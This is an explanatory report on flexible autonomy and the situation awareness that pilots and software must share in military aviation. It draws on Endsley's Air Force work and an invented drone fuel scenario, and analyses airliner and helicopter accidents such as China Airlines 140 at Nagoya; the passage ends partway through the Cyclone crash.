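# Flexible autonomy in military aircraft and the situation awareness that pilot and machine must share

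## What flexible autonomy is and why it needs shared awareness

In flexible autonomy, control of an aircraft's functions passes back and forth between a pilot and software during a mission. The software may fly the route while the pilot works the radar, hand the flying back when the weather turns bad, then take over jamming an enemy radar when the pilot is too busy to do it. A handover can cover a single task or the entire aircraft. Mica Endsley, then Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, set out the idea at length in *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), an Air Force advisory report on how people and autonomous systems should work together. She argued that pilot and software must share the same picture of the situation, or they will fail to coordinate. This requirement has since become a practical concern because the Air Force plans to fly crewed fighters alongside semi-autonomous uncrewed jets,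 which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

### Automation, autonomy and the levels between

Automation is software that does only what its designers programmed it to do, such as an autopilot that holds 20,000 feet. Autonomy refers to software with more sensors and more complex logic, which can carry out a broad order, such as "search this valley", in circumstances that nobody fully anticipated.

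The boundary between automation and autonomy is vague, and official authors draw it in different places. Endsley treats autonomy as an extension of automation, at one end of a spectrum of control. The Defense Science Board, an independent committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy more cautiously in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019), in the second volume of *Autonomous Horizons*, the series that Endsley began, decline to define the word and instead offer a working description, in which one can give an autonomous system a goal, some prohibitions and perhaps the purpose behind them, without spelling out the method.

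An aircraft's autonomy is separate from whether anybody sits in the cockpit. A pilot on the ground can fly an uncrewed aircraft by hand through a data link, and a crewed jet can have functions that run without the pilot.

Several levels lie between manual flying and full autonomy. Endsley places a function among them by asking how much of four tasks the software does: carrying out actions, monitoring and combining information, generating options, and choosing among the options. The US Air Force report lists six common levels.

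| Level of autonomy | What the software does | Aircraft example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Nothing; the pilot performs the whole task | A pilot flies an approach by hand |
| Implementation aiding | Carries out what the pilot has decided | A flight management system steers along the route that the crew entered |
| Situation awareness support | Combines scattered data into information that bears on the pilot's decisions | Sensor fusion in the F-35 fighter merges the returns of several sensors |
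| Decision aiding | Lists options and rates or ranks them | A mission computer recommends a ranked list of targets |
| Supervisory control | Runs the whole function, while the pilot sets goals and can step in | An airliner lands itself while the crew watches, ready to take over |
| Full autonomy | Runs the whole function, with no human guidance and no way to intervene | A collision avoidance system pulls an F-16 away from the ground |

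The flight management system, the target list and the F-16 are Endsley's examples; the other three are illustrations that fit her descriptions. The F-16 system is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. It continuously checks for an impending impact, projects possible escape paths, takes control at the last possible instant, recovers the aircraft and returns control to the pilot with the wings level. It doesn't fit neatly on the top rung, which by definition allows no human intervention. Elsewhere in the same report, Endsley asks for a manual override wherever software takes control on its own, and she includes collision with terrain among those cases.

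Three years before this ladder appeared, the Defense Science Board had urged the Department of Defense to stop using ladders. Its task force had reviewed many of the department's studies on levels of autonomy and judged them counterproductive because they focused on the computer rather than on the collaboration between the computer and its operator. The studies also implied that a designer could set one level for a vehicle for the whole mission. The task force pointed out that an aircraft performs several functions at once, some with a person deciding and some without, so it can be at more than one level at a time. The Board wanted designers to allocate each function explicitly and to expect the allocation to vary with the phase of the mission.

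The complaint about fixed levels does not apply to Endsley's ladder, because she assigns a level to a single function and lets it change over time. The complaint about attention to the computer still partly applies, because a level measures how much the software does but not what the pilot would need to know to take the function back. Flexible autonomy depends on the pilot having that knowledge.

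### Why control has to move

The argument for movable control is that no autonomous system will work perfectly in every situation, so the pilot will sometimes have to help with or take over any given function. Most automation to date has been brittle, meaning that it works well in the situations its designers foresaw but needs a person in others. Better software widens the range of situations it can handle. But in the US Air Force report, Endsley expects people to stay involved for the foreseeable future because more complex hardware has more ways to fail, more complex software has more room for bugs, and war produces situations that the designers never considered.

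The forecast that software would remain brittle was made in 2015, and software has improved a great deal since. Endsley gives another reason for human control that would hold even if software could fly every mission unaided. Commanders must direct their forces, judge whether a task has succeeded and coordinate with other units, so somebody must still be able to give the software orders and change them. This reason calls for control over tasks and missions, but it does not require that a pilot be able to take back the radar or the flight controls in mid-flight. The case for passing individual functions back and forth is therefore only as strong as the claim that software will remain brittle.

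Endsley thinks the pilot should usually decide when control moves between pilot and machine, because a person who makes that decision stays engaged with the function. She allows exceptions when the pilot has lost consciousness or communications, when there is no time to decide (such as when a missile is on its way), or when a collision is imminent. For the use of weapons, she keeps to the Department of Defense's requirement for human judgment.

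### Situation awareness, and how pilots lose it

Situation awareness has three levels, which are unrelated to the levels of autonomy above. The first is perception, as when a pilot notices a radar contact forty miles ahead. The second is comprehension, when she relates the contact to her goals and understands that it is a hostile fighter threatening the tanker she needs to refuel from. The third is projection, when she predicts that the fighter, at its present speed, will reach the tanker before she does. A pilot can reach the first level without the other two, and showing her accurate data does not guarantee that she reaches any of them.

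Automation tends to lower situation awareness. People who have left a function to software are slow to notice a problem and then slow to diagnose it, a state researchers call being out of the loop. The US Air Force report traces this state to three causes. Displays often give little feedback on what the automation is doing. People are poor monitors, and their vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. Finally, people who oversee a process take in information passively instead of working with it actively, as they would have to if they performed the process themselves.

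Greg Zacharias, who followed Endsley as Chief Scientist, collected airline cases of the problem. His briefing *Autonomous Horizons*, which shares its title with the report, describes a DC-10 that landed at Kennedy Airport about 50 knots above its target speed and touched down roughly halfway along the runway. A faulty automatic throttle probably caused the excess speed. The crew, who apparently were not monitoring the airspeed, never noticed.

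Flexible autonomy makes this old problem worse. Software that reaches the limit of what it can handle will hand its function back at a difficult moment, to a pilot who may have paid it little attention for an hour. According to Endsley, an intermediate level of autonomy helps because it leaves the pilot an active role, and experiments have tested how far that holds. Software that takes over a function from the pilot also needs a correct record of what the pilot was trying to achieve with it.

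### The four operations

Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members hold the same awareness of the things that both need for their decisions. This is narrower than it sounds. A pilot has no use for most of what the software computes, and only the overlap counts. (Working out what belongs in the overlap is a design task of its own.)

Even two people sitting side by side at the same displays can fail to share awareness if they have different goals or different mental models of the system. A pilot and an autonomous system have even less in common, because the software takes in data that the pilot may never see and interprets them with a computer model that probably differs from the pilot's understanding. Endsley concludes in the US Air Force report that the two must exchange all three levels of awareness: the data, what each takes the data to mean, and what each expects to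 happen next. She names four operations that depend on this exchange.

- Goal alignment: pilot and autonomy pursue the same current goal with the same priorities, and both switch when the goal changes.
- Function allocation: as assignments change, each keeps track of who is doing what, and of how able the other is to do it.
- Decision communication: each tells the other its strategies, plans and actions, so that the other can adjust related work.
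- Task alignment: each knows what the other has done on connected tasks, and whether it worked.

An accident at Nagoya in Japan shows how closely the four are linked. As Zacharias summarises it, the autopilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 kept flying a programmed go-around (the climb away from a runway after an abandoned landing) while the crew tried to stay on the glide slope (the descending path to the runway). The autopilot applied full nose-up trim, and the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed.

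The crew and autopilot were acting on different pictures of what the aircraft was supposed to be doing, and every operation failed as a result. Their goals conflicted, since the crew was landing and the autopilot was climbing away. Both were working on the aircraft's pitch, so the allocation of that function had broken down. The autopilot's plan did not reach the crew in a form that led them to change their own in time, and the crew's plan did not reach the autopilot at all. Their tasks undid each other, because the harder the crew worked to descend, the more nose-up trim they had to overcome. It is unclear from Zacharias's summary whether the crew missed the go-around mode altogether, which would be a failure of perception, or knew of it and misjudged what it was doing to the aircraft, which would be a failure of comprehension. The difference matters to a designer because a brighter mode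 light might fix a failure of perception but would do little for one of comprehension.

Auto-GCAS suggests that the amount of awareness pilot and machine must share varies. It takes control of an F-16 from the pilot and returns it while exchanging very little information. It can do so because its function is narrow, the takeover is brief and nobody disputes the goal of avoiding the ground. Endsley also observes, in the US Air Force report, that autonomy with a wider span of control has a greater need to communicate its actions to the pilot. The condition she sets on flexible autonomy should therefore matter most where pilot and software work on interdependent tasks for long periods. She bases her argument for it on decades of experience with automation and on research into human teams, which she uses as a model for human-machine teams. She cites no experiment that tested the four operations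 between a pilot and a machine.

### From the Pilot's Associate to the second volume

The Air Force had tried to build a software crew member long before 2015. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a joint programme with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to help pilots make decisions. The system had five cooperating parts. Two assessed the outside world and the state of the aircraft, two planned tactics and the mission, and the fifth connected the others to the pilot. According to *The Pilot's Associate* (1987), the purpose was to improve the pilot's situational awareness by helping to manage information and control the aircraft.

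The programme got as far as simulators. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a demonstration in March 1988 in which Lockheed's version identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, but this did not alarm the sponsors, who expected faster computers and later got them. A second demonstration in November 1989 added reasoning from imperfect sensor data. The Air Force hoped to have a system in aircraft within a few years, but by about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen.

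Another Air Force researcher, McDaniel, had earlier distinguished ten levels at which a pilot might delegate a function, in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*. McDaniel considered the higher levels more appropriate for highly reliable functions of low criticality. Auto-GCAS departs from the guidance on criticality because it has the highest level of autonomy in Endsley's scheme, for a function on which the pilot's life depends.

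In 2012 the Defense Science Board told designers to let the allocation of functions vary over a mission, and the Air Force Research Laboratory included flexible autonomy among the goals of its 2013 strategy. Endsley later tied the idea to shared situation awareness and spelled out the operations that depend on it.

According to a notice at the front, the report gives the views of the Office of the Chief Scientist, which advises the Air Force but does not decide policy. The second volume carries a similar notice. *AF releases vision for development of autonomous systems*, from the Air Force's public affairs office, accordingly calls the report a vision document. Engineers can cite either volume as expert advice, but not as an Air Force requirement.

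The second volume also uses different terms. Zacharias and colleagues acknowledge Endsley's call for flexible autonomy, then describe three kinds of flexibility that an autonomous system should have. Task flexibility lets the system change its task or goal as the mission requires, for instance from surveillance to jamming. Peer flexibility lets it switch between the roles of subordinate, equal and supervisor as the situation changes. Cognitive flexibility lets it change how it carries out a task, both at short notice and over time through learning.

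These are abilities of a machine, whereas Endsley's flexible autonomy is an arrangement between a machine and a person. An uncrewed aircraft that never handed control to anyone could still have full task and cognitive flexibility. Peer flexibility comes closest to Endsley's meaning, and Zacharias and colleagues illustrate it with Auto-GCAS. In their account, the system is subordinate until it detects a potential collision, takes charge if the pilot does not respond to its warnings, and becomes subordinate again once the pilot resumes control. Endsley had used the same system as her example of full autonomy. Both descriptions are defensible, because Endsley's concerns the few seconds of the recovery and theirs covers the whole flight, but only theirs includes control passing between pilot and system.

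## Listing what the pilot and the autonomy must both know

A designer needs to list what the pilot and the autonomy must each know to do their part, and then identify what both must know. Endsley and William Jones drew this distinction for human teams in 2001. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* that, for Endsley and Jones, team awareness means that each member knows what his or her own role requires, while shared awareness concerns only the needs that members have in common.

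Endsley and Jones named four things that shared awareness depends on: requirements (what to share), devices (the displays and links that carry it), mechanisms (chiefly the mental models that team members share) and processes (how the team works, for instance whether it makes roles clear). Requirements have to come first, because nobody can sensibly design a display without knowing what it should show.

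### From goals to information

The standard way to find a person's requirements is goal-directed task analysis, a method of interviewing experts. Jones and Endsley, in *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, break a job into goals, the decisions that each goal calls for, and the information that each decision needs. (This is Debra Jones, a different colleague.)

An overall goal usually divides into three to six main goals, which divide into subgoals. Tasks don't count as goals because they change with the equipment. A crew navigates differently in an automated cockpit than in an old one, but in both it needs to know the aircraft's position and how far it is off course. This rule suits flexible autonomy because information needs tied to goals stay the same when a task passes from pilot to software, so the designer doesn't need a new list for every possible allocation.

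Endsley, Farley and colleagues (1998), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Commercial Airline Pilots*, reached a similar conclusion about airliners. Even when an autopilot holds the course, the pilot must still make sure that it is doing so. Automation therefore adds to what she needs to know, because she must know the state of the autopilot as well as the course and the deviation from it.

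Decisions are phrased as questions that a person can answer only by combining information. Jones and Endsley generally exclude yes-or-no questions, and they move any question about a single fact down to the information requirements. For example, "How will enemy courses of action affect friendly objectives?" counts as a decision, but the yes-or-no question "Does the commander have all the information needed?" does not.

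For each decision, the analyst lists the information needed at all three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). Experts tend to answer with raw data, such as altitude, so the analyst asks why they want it. They compare it with the altitude assigned by air traffic control and with the terrain below, and both comparisons belong to comprehension. When an expert instead gives a judgement ("I need to know the enemy's strengths"), the analyst asks which facts go into it. The list should contain what the expert would ideally like to know, whether or not any current system can supply it.

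The full procedure has eight steps. The analyst reads the manuals, interviews experts one at a time, drafts the goals, and adds the decisions and information that go with each goal. Then the analyst shows parts of the draft to experts, revises it, and repeats the last two steps until the analysis covers the job. Finally, a larger group of experts checks for errors and omissions. The analyst can also watch people at work or in a simulator to see whether they look for anything missing from the list. The whole process commonly takes three to ten sessions.

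For their airline analysis, Endsley and colleagues interviewed two working airline pilots over many sessions, then sent the draft to ten others, six of whom replied. One subgoal in the analysis is to assess whether the fuel is sufficient. This requires comparing the current quantity with the fuel needed to reach the destination, the fuel needed to reach an alternate airport, and the legal minimum. The fuel needed to reach either airport depends on distance, burn rate, winds, and expected delays on the ground and in the air. Their summary by level lists fuel quantity under perception, fuel sufficiency under comprehension, and the time available on current fuel under projection.

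The two decisions listed under this subgoal are "Is fuel sufficient to reach destination with reserves?" and "Is more fuel needed?" Jones and Endsley later discouraged yes-or-no questions like these, and their objection is sound here because a yes doesn't show how much fuel is left over. For a mission that may change, a better question is how long the aircraft can stay where it is.

Haffaci (2021), who applied the method to ship pilots, calls it reliable. Its inventors, Jones and Endsley, concede that it involves a fair degree of subjectivity from both analyst and experts, which they say is true of every such method. They advise keeping an item that one expert never uses if others do, so the method is better at catching omissions than at removing unnecessary items. That is probably the right bias for a list of requirements, but it makes the next step, finding the overlap, more important.

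### A patrol with two fuel figures

The example from here on is an invented mission. A pilot in a crewed jet is on a reconnaissance patrol with one uncrewed aircraft. She is watching a road to the north. The uncrewed aircraft carries a camera, and its software is flying it in circles near a bridge. Intelligence officers expect a convoy to cross the bridge between 10:50 and 11:00, when the patrol ends.

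It is now 10:00. The uncrewed aircraft burns 20 pounds of fuel a minute on patrol. It needs 600 pounds to fly home and must land with 400 in reserve, so it has to leave the bridge with at least 1,000 pounds.

The pilot's display shows 2,400 pounds of fuel, as measured by the gauge in the aircraft's tank. The autonomy estimates 1,900 pounds by subtracting the 2,100 pounds that a flow meter has measured going to the engine from the 4,000 pounds on board at take-off. Its programmers set it to ignore the gauge whenever it reads more than 200 pounds above this estimate. Nobody yet knows which figure is right, because the gauge could be stuck or the flow meter could have drifted.

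By the pilot's figure, the uncrewed aircraft has 1,400 pounds of fuel to burn at the bridge, enough for 70 minutes, until 11:10; by the autonomy's figure, it has 900 pounds, enough for 45 minutes, until 10:45. The difference determines whether the aircraft will still be there to photograph the convoy.

### The autonomy's list and the overlap

The pilot's main goals are to photograph the convoy, keep both aircraft clear of the enemy and bring both home. To meet the third goal, she must work out how long the uncrewed aircraft can stay at the bridge. She needs to know its fuel quantity and burn rate (perception), how much fuel it has beyond what the flight home requires and how far to trust the fuel reading (comprehension), and when it must leave (projection).

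The autonomy's list is harder to draw up because Jones and Endsley devised their method for people, and a flight computer cannot be interviewed about its goals. But a designer can use the software's specification to answer the same questions: what goals the software pursues, what choices it makes in pursuing them, and which inputs, intermediate results and forecasts each choice depends on. In the US Air Force report, Endsley sketches software that would suit this method, because its "situation model" has the same layers as a goal-directed analysis, with goals and needed decisions supported by projections, comprehensions and data.

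Hand-written rules are easy to analyse in this way. A neural network that has learned when to leave the bridge may contain no quantity that corresponds to "fuel margin". Endsley warns in the same report that developers often do not fully understand how learned systems will behave. The designer would have to build in a separate calculation of the margin, or test the network to find out what it responds to.

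In the invented mission, both lists include the fuel remaining, how far to trust that figure, the latest departure time and when the convoy is expected. The jet's cabin pressure is only on the pilot's list, and the uncrewed aircraft's fuel pump pressure is only on the autonomy's.

The autonomy needs data on the wind on the way home to calculate how much fuel the flight will take, while the pilot needs only the result. Data that only one party needs can therefore produce a result that both need. A designer who compared only the data on the two lists would either leave out the fuel margin, which both need, or send the pilot a wind speed and leave her to do the arithmetic.

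### Eleven elements to share

The overlap found by such an analysis applies to only one kind of mission. In the US Air Force report, Endsley also gives a general table of eleven elements, across the three levels, that any pilot and any autonomy should share. The table below rewords her elements slightly and fills them in for the patrol at 10:00.

| Level | Shared element | Pilot's picture | Autonomy's picture |
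|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Data validity | The fuel gauge is sound | The gauge reads 500 lb too high |
| Perception | Automation status | Normal | Normal, but running without the gauge |
| Perception | Task assignments | Jet on the road, uncrewed aircraft at the bridge | The same |
| Perception | Task status | No convoy yet, 60 minutes to go | The same |
| Perception | Current goals | Photograph the convoy; land with 400 lb | The same |
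| Comprehension | Effect on the other's tasks | None; each aircraft can stay in place until 11:00 | The jet must cover the bridge from 10:45 |
| Comprehension | Effect on system and environment | 1,200 lb left at 11:00 | 700 lb left at 11:00 |
| Comprehension | Effect on goals | Convoy photographed, landing with 600 lb | Staying until 11:00 means landing with 100 lb |
| Comprehension | Ability to perform the task | Can watch the bridge until 11:10 | Can watch the bridge until 10:45 |
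| Projection | Strategies and plans | Both aircraft leave at 11:00 | The uncrewed aircraft leaves at 10:45 |
| Projection | Projected actions | At 10:50 it is over the bridge | At 10:50 it is on its way home |

Because of one doubtful reading, eight of the eleven rows no longer match. The three that still match are task assignments, task status and current goals, which are exactly what a quick radio check would cover. A pilot who asked the autonomy to confirm its task and goal would hear the right answers and carry on without noticing the mismatches.

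Endsley's table has no row for the enemy, the weather or the convoy. Its elements describe the team and its work, so information about the outside world has to come from the mission's own goal-directed analysis. The table also lacks a row for the state of the pilot, although it has one for the state of the automation. Elsewhere in the report, Endsley says that the autonomy may need to judge whether the pilot has lost attention or consciousness. "Ability to perform" can cover this, but only if the designer applies it to the pilot as well.

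Where data validity belongs is also debatable. Endsley puts it under perception, whereas the 1998 airline analysis listed the validity of the fuel indication under comprehension. Jones and Endsley advise analysts not to worry too much about such borderlines, but this one affects the design. Listing validity under perception makes it look like a light that is either green or red. In the patrol, it is a judgement based on comparing two instruments, and the pilot cannot assess it without seeing the comparison.

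### Same data, different conclusions

Suppose the pilot's display shows the gauge reading, the flow meter's total and the take-off fuel, which is all the fuel data the autonomy has. She may still conclude that the aircraft has 2,400 pounds on board, because in her mental model the gauge measures fuel and the flow meter measures how hard the engine is working. The autonomy's model also uses the flow meter for a second estimate of the remaining fuel. The pilot and the autonomy can therefore reach different conclusions about when the aircraft must leave, even though they have the same data.

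This is why Endsley calls for exchanging interpretations as well as data. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill, in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*, trace the idea to Shannon and Weaver's mathematical theory of communication, which separated the problem of transmitting a message accurately from the problem of whether its meaning leads the receiver to act as intended. A better data link helps with the first problem. Caldwell and colleagues stress that the second arises in both directions between people and machines.

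Some evidence on the other side comes from Endsley's review of four years of accidents involving major US airlines, cited by Endsley and colleagues. Endsley identified 32 errors of situation awareness, of which 23 were failures of perception, seven of comprehension and only two of projection. A designer might reasonably infer that the main task is to convey the data.

That inference would not be justified for a pilot and a machine. The review counted errors by human crews, whose members have similar training and will usually draw similar conclusions from the same instrument. A pilot and software may not, so a larger share of their misunderstandings is likely to arise at the higher levels. The figures don't show how much larger that share would be, but they do show that the basic data still have to arrive and be noticed.

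In the patrol, the autonomy could send the pilot its fuel estimate of 1,900 pounds, its departure time of 10:45, and a notice that it is ignoring the gauge. Research on transparency displays deals with how to present such information. The departure time alone would alert her, but she might well overrule it because her own display shows plenty of fuel. If she also knows that the autonomy is ignoring the gauge, she can call for a check. A working gauge should fall by 100 pounds in five minutes. If it stays at 2,400, it is stuck, and the uncrewed aircraft should leave at 10:45. If it falls by 100 pounds, she still can't be sure the reading is right, because a gauge can fall at the correct rate and still read 500 pounds too high.

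### Must awareness be shared at all?

Some researchers think the search for an overlap starts from the wrong idea. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues have argued since 2006 that situation awareness belongs to a whole system of people and equipment. In Gao and colleagues' account of this theory of distributed awareness, each member of the system has its own subgoals and so needs its own view of the situation. These views must be compatible but need not be the same. Members pass each other specific information when needed, in a form the receiver can decode, and the system's awareness emerges from these transactions.

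Much of this is compatible with Endsley's theory. Five years earlier, she and William Jones had limited shared awareness to what team members all need to know. Under either theory, the pilot must learn about 10:45 but can ignore the fuel pump.

The rest of the objection concerns the word "same". For the autonomy, 10:45 is a limit set by fuel, while for the pilot it is the start of a fifteen-minute gap in the watch on the bridge. Because comprehension depends on goals, two parties with different tasks will comprehend even a shared item differently. Endsley's own table reflects this. Under comprehension, the autonomy's column lists the effect of tasks on the human's work, and the pilot's column lists their effect on the autonomy's work. Stanton and Salmon are therefore right about comprehension, and a designer should not require identical understanding at that level. Each party only needs to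 know what an event means for its own task and for the other's. But a clock time or a quantity of fuel should be the same for both.

An accident described by Endsley and colleagues shows why it can be dangerous to rely on information being available somewhere in the system. In December 1978, the crew of a DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while diagnosing a landing gear problem. The captain did not recognise that fuel was running low, despite indications from his crew. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

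The knowledge was in the cockpit, but the captain did not base his decision on it. A distributed theorist can accurately call this a failed transaction, and Endsley can just as accurately call it a failure to share a common requirement. Endsley's version is easier to use in advance, because a designer can write "fuel state" on the captain's list and check that the design gets it to him. The distributed version may be more useful for large formations, where no single member could know everything and the designer has to work out who needs which item next. For one pilot and one uncrewed aircraft, the two lead to nearly the same design.

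Gao and colleagues favor the distributed view and try to extend it to human-machine teams. In their Agent Teaming Situation Awareness framework, the person and the AI each have a cycle in which observation of the world updates a model, the model guides action, and action changes the world. A "transactive part" links these two cycles to a third, which belongs to the team. It carries what each party contributes to the team's joint understanding of the team, the task and the means of communication. Plans and the allocation of functions then depend on that understanding.

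Gao and colleagues contrast this with Endsley's team model, in which they say intelligent machines are devices that a human team uses. That description fits her work on human teams but not the US Air Force report, which already treats the autonomy as the other party. The framework Gao and colleagues built from earlier theories is also much less useful than goal-directed analysis for producing a list, because it provides no procedure for deciding which items two particular agents have to exchange.

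The list of what the pilot and the autonomy must both know does not rank its items. Goal-directed analysis leaves priorities out on purpose, because they change with the situation. But people can focus on only a few things at once, while software can treat all its information equally or reorder it at will. Endsley and colleagues observe that serious errors often begin when an item becomes secondary and then drops out of awareness altogether, as fuel did at Portland.

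At 10:00 on the patrol, fuel is secondary for a pilot focused on a road, while the autonomy constantly recalculates it. A shared list therefore needs rules for when an item should become a higher priority for the pilot. In this case, the rule could be to alert her as soon as the latest departure time falls before the end of the patrol.

### What it means for software to have awareness

Nothing so far requires the autonomy to be conscious. In the US Air Force report, Endsley describes the software's situation model as "analogous to human situation awareness" and defines it by what it does. The model combines sensor inputs into an assessment of the current situation, projects what will happen next, and supports decisions. It also supplies default values when data are missing, reorders goals as the situation changes, and represents its own uncertainty.

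This gives a designer a workable test. The autonomy counts as aware of its fuel margin if it calculates the margin, keeps the figure current, bases its choices on it and can report it. The uncrewed aircraft on the patrol passes this test for fuel. It would fail for the convoy if its software recorded pictures until a preset time without representing when the trucks were due. The autonomy could not then detect that leaving at 10:45 defeated the purpose of the flight, and only the pilot would meet the requirement to know the convoy's expected time.

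Endsley adds a harder requirement, that each party be able to predict the other, so the autonomy needs a model of how the pilot sees the battle. A full model may take a research programme, but a small part of it would be easy to build. The uncrewed aircraft transmits the gauge reading that appears on the pilot's display, so its software can compare the figure she sees with the one it is using. A difference of 500 pounds is a good sign that she or the autonomy has the wrong picture.

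Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, conclude that intelligent autonomous systems cannot generate shared awareness with people. They point out that people and machines can receive the same battlefield information and give it contradictory meanings. They argue that such systems lack requisite variety (roughly, a range of responses as wide as the range of situations), the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and an algedonic feedback loop. The last is a term from cybernetics for signals akin to pain and pleasure that warn a system of serious trouble.

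How much of this a designer has to accept depends on how shared situation awareness is defined. Humr and colleagues draw on a strict definition, which requires a group to understand a situation in the same way and judge alike how it will unfold. The uncrewed aircraft does not meet that standard. Endsley's definition requires agreement only on a limited list of common requirements, which software can meet item by item. A fuel program that compares leaving at 10:45 with leaving at 11:00 already weighs alternatives, though only with the variables its designers gave it.

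The objection about variety is harder to dismiss. If the software has no category for a stuck gauge or a misinformed pilot, it cannot share awareness of either, however good the data link. The autonomy's list should therefore contain only what the software represents. If the pilot's decisions depend on something the software does not represent, the designer has to either extend the software or assign that item to the pilot alone and tell her so.

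## Keeping the pilot and the autonomy on the same goal

A pilot and an autonomous system can end up pursuing different goals in three ways. The pilot's goal may change without anyone entering the change into the system. The software may enter a mode, such as landing or climbing away, with a goal the pilot does not know is active. Or its designers may have built or trained it for an objective that never quite matched the pilot's. A timely message to the system would resolve the first problem, and a clear display might reveal the second, but neither helps when the software was built or trained for the wrong objective.

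In the US Air Force report, Endsley illustrates mismatched goals with a pilot who wants to go around while the autonomy is landing the aircraft. In the 1994 Nagoya crash, which killed 264 people, the crew was trying to land while the automation was in go-around mode.

### China Airlines 140

On the evening of 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. On the A300, the flight director displays guidance to the pilots and holds the mode that the autopilots adopt when they are switched on. The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail, which the autopilot tilts to trim the aircraft. The elevators are the hinged surfaces at its rear edge, which the pilot moves with the control wheel. The stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevators, so it overpowers them when the two are opposed.

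The timings below come from the official Japanese investigation, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

| Seconds | What the crew did | What the automation and aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer accidentally triggered the GO lever, which commands a go-around, at about 1,070 feet | The flight director changed to go-around mode and thrust rose |
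| 5 | The captain told him that he had triggered the lever, then to "disengage it" | The aircraft levelled off above the glide path |
| 13 | One of the pilots engaged both autopilots without saying so; the first officer kept pushing the nose down | The autopilots took up go-around mode and began tilting the stabiliser nose-up |
| 25 | The captain remarked that the first officer was using go-around mode | The mode did not change |
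| 31 | The first officer was still pushing | The stabiliser came close to its nose-up limit |
| 40 | The captain again said that the aircraft was in go-around mode | The mode did not change |
| 44 | The first officer disconnected the autopilots | The stabiliser stayed where it was |
| 52 | The first officer had reported that he still could not push the nose down | A stall protection function applied maximum thrust |
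| 58 | The captain took over and pushed the control wheel fully forward | The aircraft climbed |
| 66 | The captain called for the GO lever and increased thrust | The nose rose steeply, eventually to 52 degrees |
| 86 | The crew tried to recover | The aircraft, already stalled, began to fall from about 1,730 feet |
| 100 | | The aircraft hit the ground beside the runway |

An autopilot acts on a target and a record of the aircraft's state, and these can be compared with what the crew believed, even though an autopilot has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. The crew believed that they were landing and that pushing forward would bring the aircraft back to the glide path. The autopilots' target was a climb, so they trimmed against the first officer's push as they would have against any other force holding the nose down.

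Zacharias's summary left open whether the crew had missed the go-around mode or had misjudged its effect. The voice recording mostly settles the question, because the captain named the mode aloud twice while the autopilots were engaged. A brighter mode light would have given him no new information. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or what happens when a pilot overrides the autopilot.

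The pilots lacked a cue that the stabiliser was moving. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* reports that the trim indicators and trim wheels were on the centre pedestal, outside the view of a pilot looking ahead, in a cockpit darkened for a night approach. An audible warning of stabiliser movement worked only when a pilot used the electric trim switches, and the design silenced it while an autopilot was in command. The first officer's pushing on the control column also hid the problem, because for a while the elevators cancelled the effect of the stabiliser and the aircraft flew level and then descended, much as he wanted.

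The crew seem to have tried to change the goal. The Commission inferred that they had only pressed the LAND button, which did not cancel go-around mode on this aircraft because the pilots first had to select other modes for both lateral and vertical guidance. Shortly after the autopilots were off, the captain was still asking about land mode. Being able to enter a new goal therefore does not keep the pilot and the autonomy aligned if the entry has no effect and the crew carry on as if it had worked.

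In most modes, a push or pull of more than 15 kilograms on the control wheel disconnected the autopilot, but in land and go-around modes it did not. In those two modes, the pilot could move the elevators against the autopilot, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser however hard he pushed. According to the FAA, the designers had assumed that crews would not make long or continuous inputs with the automatic system engaged.

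There was already evidence against that assumption. In March 1985 the crew of another A300 pushed against an engaged autopilot during a descent until the stabiliser reached its limit, though they recovered. In January 1989 a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the GO levers and pushed forward while the autopilot trimmed the other way. In June 1993 Airbus issued a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, above 400 feet, when the pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force. Airbus classed the change as recommended rather than mandatory, and China Airlines put it off until the aircraft needed other maintenance. The Nagoya conflict began at about 1,040 feet, well within the altitude range the modification covered.

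Two further details matter for systems more capable than an A300's. First, the stall protection function had its own goal, to prevent a stall by adding thrust. Because the engines hang under the wings, extra thrust pitches the nose up, and with the stabiliser already at its limit this made a stall more likely. A pilot may therefore have to stay aligned with several automatic functions, each sensible by itself. Second, the autopilots were off from the 44th second, so nothing on board was still attempting to go around. The crew and the automation no longer had conflicting goals, but the aircraft was still in the state that the conflict had produced.

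### The Cyclone

On 29 April 2020, a Canadian CH-148 Cyclone helicopter was returning to the frigate HMCS *Fredericton* in the Ionian Sea with four crew and two passengers. According to the Government of Canada's *CH148822 Cyclone* (2021), it passed the ship on the port side, turned left to fly back past it, and began a final left turn astern to set up its approach. Crews call this manoeuvre, a tight reversal at low altitude, a return to target. Partway through, the helicopter stopped responding as the pilots would have expected. It descended into the water at high energy, and all six people died.

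Some flight directors only display guidance, but the Cyclone's flies the aircraft. The pilot overrode it by hand during the turn, while it was still engaged and set to hold an airspeed. Global News (2021), citing a military board of inquiry, reported that he pointed the nose up and used the pedals to swing the tail round, in a manoeuvre lasting less than 20 seconds.

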